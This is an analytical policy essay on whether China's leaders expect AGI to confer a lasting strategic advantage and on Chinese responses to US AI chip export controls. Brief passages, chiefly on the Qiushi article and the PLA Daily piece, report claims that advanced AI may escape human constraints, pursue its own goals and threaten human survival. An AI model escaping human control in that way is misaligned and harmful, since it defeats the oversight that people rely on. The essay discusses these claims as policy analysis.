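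Other Chinese writers clearly use the term in the stronger sense. *Global AI Governance and China's Approach*, a consultation draft from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, equates it with "strong AI" and says AI could change the balance of power between states. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition.

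Chinese has a clearer word for superintelligence, *chaoji rengong zhineng*. A commentator discussed it with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi in *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (*People's Daily*, 2026) and distinguished it from *tongyong* AI, about which people were "full of enthusiasm". Party drafters could therefore use the term to refer unambiguously to a machine far beyond human ability.

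The English phrase "super intelligence" is less useful as evidence now that the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A joint document that uses the phrase may be about chatbots or traffic cameras, so the wording doesn't show whether Beijing expects machines to surpass people.

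### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

The fullest case that AGI is central to Beijing's plans is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. He argues that the Party sees developing AGI and spreading AI through the economy as supporting each other, so analysts are wrong to treat them as alternatives. In his account, wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control of the underlying technology.

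Johnson traces the goal back to 2017, when the national AI plan called for theoretical work on "general" (*tongyong*) AI. His best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped set up in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is much more than a versatile chatbot. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore new paths to *tongyong* AI, including brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for *tongyong* AI software in 2024, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

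Much of Johnson's remaining evidence depends on the ambiguous term *tongyong*. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both *tongyong* large models and industry-specific models. *Tongyong* here plainly means "not specialized", but Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. He also says that the August 2025 AI Plus document made "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernization, although the passages he quotes are about software agents and large models. The translator of Rong and Hu similarly objects that most of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI.

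Johnson translates *zhanling xianji*, Xi's April 2025 phrase about seizing the early opening, as "seize the decisive opportunity" and, later in the same article, as "gaining the upper hand". The Chinese phrase contains no word for "decisive", so a reader who saw only the first translation might wrongly think Xi had said that an early lead in AI would settle the contest.

William Hannas and colleagues at CSET reached a similar conclusion earlier, mainly by studying laboratories. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes work at about 30 organizations on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and concludes that China sees this research as moving towards general AI. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human thought, and says China's leaders want a "first-mover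 advantage".

This work is useful because it shows that anyone who looks for a Chinese AGI project only in giant data centres for language models could miss a brain-inspired one, which might not need them. It is weaker evidence of what China's leaders expect, because governments fund many lines of research without believing that each will succeed, and "first-mover advantage" is a business term for a head start that competitors often overcome.

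Johnson and the CSET researchers say the stakes are high, but neither shows that China's leaders expect one country to gain a permanent lead. Johnson thinks success would narrow the gap with American companies and bring AI models under Party control. Beijing could want both and still expect the United States to remain a serious rival.

### The case that it is not

In *Does China Care About AGI?*, published in February 2026, RAND's Kyle Chan found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, according to the translator of Rong and Hu. The five-year plan published the next month fits this pattern, with a single line on AGI.

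Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University also sees little sign of an AGI effort directed by China's top leaders. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He has argued elsewhere that talk of a race serves the interests of Western companies. Those interests are a reason to check the companies' claims about China carefully, but they don't make the claims false.

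ChinaTalk presented the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and judged that the Skeptic had the better case. The Skeptic mainly argued that China had no crash programme for AGI. Xi sometimes recalls "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era campaign that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but he had not used it as a model for building AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer thought Ding was only reassuring the Americans, which is possible.

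The Skeptic also cited Baidu, which demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and then waited months for the internet regulator to let it open the service to the public. A government that believed every month counted would hesitate to hold up its own companies. But the licence covered public release, and Baidu could keep training better models while it waited. The delay shows that the leaders cared about controlling what chatbots tell the public. It is weaker evidence of how urgent they thought the research was.

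Some Chinese writers reject human-level AI as a goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University, praises China's practical approach over "speculative breakthroughs towards AGI" and compares the current boom to the dot-com bubble. In *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026), Yang Jianlei warns that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to "strategic misjudgement". Yang sees AI as a new tool of production in the Marxist sense, with no mind of its own. He wants China to stop following the Western method of simply adding more computing power and electricity, and to learn from the problems its factories need to solve.

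The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from civilian policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he cannot see into China's defence sector, where a government might well put a project it considered decisive. The lack of a crash programme to build AGI is also hard to interpret while China is short of advanced chips, since leaders who badly wanted AGI might still conclude that they could not win the race.

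### What the founders believe

The heads of China's AI companies are much clearer about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." According to ChinaTalk, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s. Tang Jie of Zhipu described his company's work as research on AGI, superintelligence and how to align it with human aims.

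Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a business case for AGI. He expects it to do more than 80% of what people can do, and because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025, he went further, saying that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI.

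By late 2026, some of these companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of recursive self-improvement "very plain". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu and Tang Jie seem to be exceptions.

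Founders also have reasons to sound ambitious, since they need investors and engineers. But they claim that AGI is coming, or that it will make a lot of money, which is different from claiming that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Liu Shengyu, an ordinary researcher at DeepSeek, came closer to that idea in a September 2026 blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes low-level code that makes AI run faster on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would continue without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

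Liu imagines a future in which a few companies own nearly everything and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He asks readers what society would look like if the American company Anthropic "controlled the world's most advanced AI forever". He takes a permanent lead seriously, but he fears that a company, rather than a country, would hold it. He proposes supplying the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone, so he must think competitors can still prevent such a lead. His post attracted wide attention in China but carries no official authority.

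Officials do hear from these companies. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Li's meeting was reportedly about the government's annual work report, and the finished report promoted AI Plus, the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concluded that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to back AGI, he seemed to have failed. Liang's experience suggests that the government does not readily adopt a founder's convictions, though Johnson treats Wu's remarks about superintelligence as a sign of what the "Party-state" believes.

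American arguments about AGI also reach Chinese readers, though often without the parts about China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese version of "AI 2027", an American scenario in which AI automates its own research. That version left out everything about China. A financial news service translated almost all of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei but omitted the paragraph that called the Communist Party a threat. Senior officials can presumably get the originals, but people who read only these versions may learn why AI could improve itself very quickly and miss the argument about which country would end up in charge.

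### A general's article on AGI and war

*PLA Daily* published Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's article on 21 January 2025. Both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, which helps train the PLA's senior commanders. Hu was a major general and led the design of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military awards. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

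The article filled much of page seven, in the newspaper's military forum, as part of a series on intelligentized warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. It was a signed academic article in a regular venue for debate, so its authority comes mainly from Hu's reputation. Still, it shows that an expert whom Xi had honoured took AGI seriously and that the newspaper's editors were willing to print his views.

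Rong and Hu begin with the opinion that large AI models only improve existing weapons. They compare these models with cyber weapons, which many countries once expected to transform war and which now look overrated. They argue that AGI is "entirely different". It would react faster and know more than any person, but they think its greatest effect would come from speeding up science and technology. The American argument that AGI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage also relies on this speedup.

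They also consider that an AGI war could be so one-sided that the weaker side would have no chance to act, and they ask whether simulations might settle a war before it began. They suggest that because AGI would favour the attacker, a country's best defence might be to strike first. They end by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike". The PLA would have little reason to fear such a strike unless an enemy might get AGI first or use it better.

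Yet Rong and Hu don't expect the advantage to belong to one country for long. They say AGI would be easy to combine with weapons and, unlike nuclear technology, easy to use and especially likely to spread. They worry as much about many countries rushing immature weapons into battle as about one country dominating the others. They are also unsure whether AGI could serve as the ultimate deterrent. A country would frighten its enemies less if it refused to let AGI fire weapons, but allowing it would hand life-and-death decisions to a machine.

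The article expresses doubt that people could control AGI once it surpassed them, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case where a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. It still argues that "human nature" decides the outcome of wars and that AGI can never grasp war in practice. The article therefore combines the claim that AGI would transform war with the older PLA teaching that people remain decisive.

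The article also uses "AGI" inconsistently. The translator argues that Rong and Hu used the English acronym to make clear that they meant human-level AI, and the editor's introduction defines the term that way. But Rong and Hu also call large language models, which already existed, "a representative form of AGI", so some of what they say about AGI may describe the chatbots of 2025.

They also may not have studied the research closely. They credit Cornell University with an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks, but Cornell's only role was hosting the online archive where the paper appeared. They may have relied on press reports, which often made the same mistake.

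The newspaper's editor, Ye Chaoyang, added a more cautious note, recalling that people tend to overestimate a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He also wrote that AI researchers who think they have come 90% of the way often find they have barely covered 10%. According to the translator, Rong and Hu's article led to no visible further discussion, and PLA writing then turned to practical subjects such as buying equipment and using DeepSeek's models. If the PLA's leaders had taken up the idea of an AGI surprise strike, later articles would probably have discussed how to prevent one, unless the subject had become secret.

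### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published online an article signed Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints (脱离人类约束), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

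Translators disagree about *zhineng baofa*. *Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, a war breaking out or an industry suddenly growing. The LessWrong blogger translates the phrase as "intelligence explosion", which in AI research means that AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one faster. But the blogger notes that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". A common Chinese term for the technical idea is *zhineng baozha*, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. The Tsinghua and Alibaba draft uses *baofa* in the looser sense, for the rapid growth of generative AI.

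The rest of Qing Yuan's article favours the technical meaning. Qing Yuan describes AI as capable of "autonomous iteration" and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continually evolving on their own, and that their abilities keep making leaps that traditional tests cannot predict. Given these claims, and because *zhineng baofa* appears in a sentence about AI with its own goals, Qing Yuan probably had self-improvement in mind. Even if "burst" is the better translation, the warning about human survival is unambiguous.

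According to the blogger, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy Matt Sheehan called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Zeng Yi had told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that AI could replace humans and cause their extinction, the news site Guancha (2026) reported. But Zeng is an academic who runs an AI safety institute, and his job is to give such warnings. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors would have made a deliberate choice to publish a sentence about the end of humanity.

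The website repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, in a shorter article that directed readers to Qing Yuan's. Nobody with the power to stop it seems to have objected in the eleven days between the two articles.

This does not make the warning Party policy. The article is signed Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name, and the journal gives no post or institution for that name. In June, the same website had published Yang Jianlei's essay, which treats fears about machines replacing people as a misconception. In September, Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times. The Party press was publishing both views in 2026, so the November article is better evidence that officials can now discuss the danger in public than that the leaders have decided how serious it is.

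Qing Yuan's proposals are also mild for someone warning about human survival. Qing Yuan asks governments to keep AI under human control, share tools that detect deepfakes and trace software flaws, and work through the United Nations. Because countries distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggests starting with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The proposals don't include slowing down or limiting the training of powerful models.

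The warning also supports a diplomatic argument. Qing Yuan says no country can manage these risks alone and criticizes "individual countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Frightening risks make that criticism more persuasive because they give other governments a reason to include China. Qing Yuan could have this motive and still believe the warning.

Qing Yuan shares some premises of the argument for a decisive strategic advantage but reaches a different conclusion. The article says that AI may start to improve itself very quickly and that it is reshaping the distribution of power between countries. It also complains that a few rich countries have 87% of large models. But it says an AI that escapes control would endanger every country, including the one that built it. A leader who agreed with Qing Yuan would fear an American intelligence explosion without assuming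 that the United States would gain from it.

### What would tell the two cases apart

Most of the public evidence so far is compatible with more than one belief. Some developments would be much more informative.

| Subject | What would suggest that leaders expect a lasting lead | The public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Party documents | A plan or readout says what the first country to reach superintelligence would gain | One modest line on AGI in the five-year plan |
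| Organization | A central body takes chips and researchers from competing companies for one project | Analysts have found no such body |
| Military writing | Senior officers plan how to prevent or survive an AGI strike | No visible follow-up to Rong and Hu |
| Open models | The government stops companies from giving away their best systems | Leading companies still publish theirs |
| Diplomacy | Beijing seeks binding limits on the most advanced AI while it is behind | Beijing has rejected calls to slow down |

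A change in wording alone would be weak evidence, since officials can easily add AGI to a list of technologies. The evidence would be stronger if the government also reorganized its companies. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider its view if the state or major investors began radically concentrating resources while changing their public tone.

In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), Zhou Li notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their leading models. Zhou presents this as a strength and says China's gap with the United States at the frontier keeps narrowing. This openness suggests that Beijing expects to gain more from wide use of the models than from keeping them secret, because a government that expected a permanent advantage would not want rivals to copy its best system.

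But releasing models openly also suits a country that is behind. Free Chinese models take customers from American companies and attract developers around the world, while the United States learns little from them. Beijing's willingness to allow open releases would be much better evidence of its views if a Chinese company moved clearly ahead. Letting that company publish its best model would be hard to reconcile with a belief in a winner-takes-all race.

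China's diplomacy is harder to interpret. A country that thought its rival was about to gain an unbeatable lead should welcome almost any agreement that slowed the rival down. In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported a call to "pace the frontier" (The Straits Times), and Beijing could have tried to hold them to it. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing instead saw such calls as an attempt to hold China back.

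This counts somewhat against the idea that China's leaders expect an imminent and permanent American victory. But they may have believed the danger was real and assumed the Americans would cheat. A Chinese offer to accept inspections of its own data centres in return for inspections of American ones would suggest that Beijing does fear a lasting American lead, because it would be giving up secrecy to prevent one.

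## How Chinese officials and experts read US chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. China's leaders have had to decide how hard to retaliate, how strongly to favour Chinese chips and, since 2025, whether to let Chinese companies buy the American chips that Washington is willing to allow into China again. Because these decisions involve trade-offs, they are better evidence of what the leaders believe about AI than most official statements.

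### What Washington restricts, and why

Training a large AI model can take tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded certain limits on speed and on how fast they exchange data. It would normally refuse these licences. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading training chips of the time. The same rules restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make those chips.

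Washington has revised the rules repeatedly, and not always to tighten them.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Lowers the limits to catch slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and blacklists about 140 more organizations |
| January 2025 | Creates a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
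| April to July 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20, a still weaker Nvidia chip for China, then allows them again |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

In 2022, the Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons for the chip controls. It said China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a wider aim, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the Biden administration reportedly also wanted to secure a lead over China in AGI.

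The November 2026 rule deals with chips that never enter China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) explains that Chinese companies had been using advanced chips remotely, through data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

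Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Companies that train leading models use many times that number. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

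### What officials have said since 2022

The day after the United States issued the first controls, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022, China challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization. In both responses, China treated the controls mainly as a violation of fair trade.

Xi complained in broader terms. According to the Chinese account, he told Biden in Bali in November 2022 that starting a trade war or a technology war violated the principles of a market economy. He made his best-known charge on 6 March 2023, when, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, he told political advisers from private business that Western countries led by the United States had carried out all-around containment (遏制), encirclement (围堵) and suppression (打压) against China, which had brought severe challenges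 to its development. Xi was explaining the difficulties of the preceding years and did not single out chips or AI in that sentence.

Xi linked containment to technology more directly in November 2023, when, according to the Foreign Ministry, he told Biden in California that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain its development and deprive its people of their right to develop. In a phone call the following April, he warned that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington kept containing its high-tech industries.

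These are Xi's clearest statements that the controls are meant to hold back China's growth. But he was describing an American motive and could have made the same complaint about controls on jet engines or medicines, so neither statement implies that he thought AI would be decisive.

By 2026, officials had settled on a different phrase. In his Shanghai speech that July, Xi urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Mao used almost the same words on 12 November, when a reporter asked about a university that had reportedly obtained H200s despite the controls. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that she also objected to "discriminatory lists", presumably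 US blacklists.

Two ministries responded to the remote-access rule in stronger language on 17 November. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its own law in other countries. Guo said the United States was interfering in normal trade and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 3 December, after the head of Nvidia attended a closed hearing in Congress, Mao said only that China's position on the controls was consistent, the Beijing News reported.

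Xi himself was much milder in November. Two days after Washington announced the rule, he gave a speech opposing "protectionism", according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026). In talks with Trump the next day, he asked both sides to strengthen communication on trade and "address each other's concerns", according to Xinhua. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the talks.

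Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains this restraint in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She says officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration, so they want to protect the relationship with Trump himself. If she is right, Xi's tone depends on whom he is dealing with, so his mildness in November is weak evidence of how much he thinks the chips matter, and his bluntness with Biden may be equally weak evidence.

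### Is "containment" about AI?

Chinese officials have made very similar charges about American policy in other fields. Their use of the word would be good evidence of a belief about AI if they used it only, or much more often, when discussing AI.

| Subject | Speaker and date | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Foreign Ministry paper, February 2023 | Washington overstretched national security to suppress Huawei |
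| China's development as a whole | Xi, March 2023 | All-around containment, encirclement and suppression |
| Alliances | Foreign Minister Qin Gang, March 2023 | The US strategy for the Indo-Pacific aims to encircle China |
| Technology | Xi to Biden, November 2023 | Stifling technology is a way to contain China's development |
| Tariffs | Chinese government, April 2025 | Typical unilateral bullying |
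| AI chips | Foreign Ministry, November 2026 | Typical economic coercion |

Chinese officials have added AI to a complaint they were already making about US policy, and telecoms is the most useful comparison. Washington put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its export blacklist in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The Foreign Ministry later described that case with the same phrase about national security that Xi applied to AI in 2026. Qin also used "containment" for American policy in general, saying in March 2023 that what Washington called competition was really all-around containment and suppression.

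Three specialists from the Asia Society's China centre talked to Chinese officials, researchers and company staff at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. That suggests technology had moved to the centre of the dispute, although a trade truce had made tariffs less urgent by then, and people at an AI conference would naturally complain about chips.

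### A blockade, a spur or something to bargain over

Chinese officials most often describe the controls as an attempt to freeze their country's development. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a version of this argument in his September essay when he listed "technological monopoly" among AI's dangers. Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead gives them good reason for this view, since a country seeking such a lead will want its rival to move slowly.

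Chinese officials are less willing to discuss the controls as a military measure, although that was how Washington first explained them. They reject this explanation by accusing the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, without discussing what the PLA might do with the chips. Accepting it would mean conceding that the PLA needs American technology. But Chai and Hsieh, writing in Taiwan, cited the restrictions as one reason the PLA would struggle to catch up in military AI.

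Yang Jianlei of Beihang University, whose essay in a Party journal warned against panic over AI, sees the controls as encouraging self-reliance. He argues that "external pressure often stimulates innovation" and that a country that can't buy a key component has to look for improvements in the underlying design, the software and the system as a whole.

Yang's admissions are more informative than his optimism, since any author in a Party journal would be likely to find something positive to say. He writes that China has still not fundamentally changed its dependence on others for high-end training chips, and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks for building AI. His deeper worry is that Chinese researchers have grown used to improving on other people's ideas. Neither American nor Chinese chips would solve that problem.

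Others in China play down the shortage. In a March 2026 *Global Times* headline, an analyst described Nvidia's chips as having gone from "essential" to "optional". Graylin's contacts were less confident. They put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones and said engineers lost a lot of time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Even so, Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

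Many of the same contacts treated the controls as negotiable. Their most frequent request was that Washington remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They thought it more realistic to ask for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, than for the machines that print the finest circuits. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own listings, while Huawei had accepted that its listing was permanent. Several people argued that if Washington really cared about AI safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of it cut corners on testing. The argument may be sound, but they also had an interest in making it because they wanted the chips.

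Delisting a few companies would seem a modest request if China's leaders thought AI would soon decide the balance of power. But Graylin's contacts did not speak for the leadership, and they may have asked only for what they thought they could get. They also doubted that the United States would keep an agreement, which gives China a reason to build its own chips whatever Washington offers.

### Retaliation over minerals

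China dominates the supply of several metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In July 2023, it announced that it would require export licences for two of them, gallium and germanium. In December 2024, one day after Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing announced a much stricter measure against the United States.

That measure's first clause bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The second generally bans dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and requires stricter checks on graphite. Beijing suspended the second clause for a year in November 2025 during a truce in the trade war. On 24 November 2026, it extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control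 measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy linked to the Commerce Ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension also works as a threat, because it lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, and will run out shortly after the 10 January deadline for extending the trade truce.

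China's clause restricting exports to military users has stayed in force throughout. China therefore limits exports for the same kind of reason that it calls overstretched when the United States cites it. Chinese officials evidently accept that a state may withhold goods that would help a rival's armed forces, but they object to how widely the United States applies this principle.

Beijing used its most powerful mineral controls, those on rare earths, in disputes other than the one over chips. It began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, and greatly expanded the requirement that October, after Washington had widened its blacklist to cover subsidiaries of listed companies. Carmakers and arms manufacturers around the world depend on these metals. One might expect leaders who saw AI chips as the key to world power to have restricted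 rare earths in 2022 or 2023. They may have held back because the damage to China's own trade would have been too great, or because its export control system was not ready.

Other Chinese retaliation has had even less to do with AI chips. In August 2026, China tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and listed six American organizations, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). China was responding to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies.

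### The chips Beijing did not want

In July 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing performance, as the US measures it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider control them.

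Lutnick's remark reportedly offended Chinese officials, but the policy predated it. Xi had told officials at the April 2025 study session to concentrate resources on high-end chips. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, called this bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He predicted that the two countries would build separate AI systems no matter how far Washington relaxed its controls.

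The H200 was a harder test of the policy because it was much better than the H20. In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales, but Beijing hesitated for months. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

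The first H200s reached China in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, although technology companies wanted the chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

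If someone could link all 600,000 chips in storage and run them at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations. That is about 100 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, an American research group.

The state has created a market for Chinese chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At the July 2026 conference it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips into a single system. Graylin thinks this approach is expensive but workable for training models, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running them.

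### Would leaders who expected AI to be decisive turn chips away?

The simplest explanation is that China's leaders don't expect AGI, or at least not soon. A government that believed the next two years would settle the balance of power would want every usable chip immediately, wherever it came from. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, which supports this explanation. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

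The other explanation is that China's leaders take AI very seriously and fear depending on the United States for it. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so a Chinese company that planned around American chips could suddenly lose its supply. Companies that can buy Nvidia's chips also have little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, so Huawei earns less and improves its chips more slowly.

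Whether it makes sense for China to import US chips depends on when its leaders expect AI to matter most. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China can import 300 units of computing power this year before Washington cuts it off, and Chinese factories make 100 units in the first year. The factories' output would grow by 60% a year without imports, but by only 30% with them, because customers prefer Nvidia.

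| Total computing power after | With imports | Without imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 | 100 |
| 2 years | 530 | 260 |
| 3 years | 699 | 516 |
| 4 years | 919 | 926 |
| 5 years | 1,204 | 1,581 |

A leader who expected AI to become decisive in two years would buy the chips, so refusing them is evidence against a belief that AI will be decisive very soon. Refusal fits quite well with a belief that AI will be decisive in the 2030s, because a leader who expected that moment in five years would refuse the chips.

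The example assumes that a lack of customers holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they already sell everything they can make, imports would do them little harm, so China would gain little by refusing imports. The requests for access to TSMC suggest that manufacturing is a serious limit, as does the estimate by Graylin's contacts that China is about five years from a usable domestic version of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If so, leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong looks harmful to China, even if its government is patient.

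The refusal looks like a smaller sacrifice once foreign data centres are taken into account. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, through partners abroad. Beijing could therefore keep American chips out of the mainland and protect Huawei's home market while still letting its best laboratories use better hardware elsewhere. This weakens both explanations, because the refusal does not show that leaders were relaxed about AI or that they would sacrifice much to avoid dependence.

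Security is another possible motive. Officials who suspected a backdoor would not want American chips in government or military systems, even if they urgently wanted AI. But that concern applies much less to a company training a shopping assistant, and Beijing approved some H200s for commercial firms.

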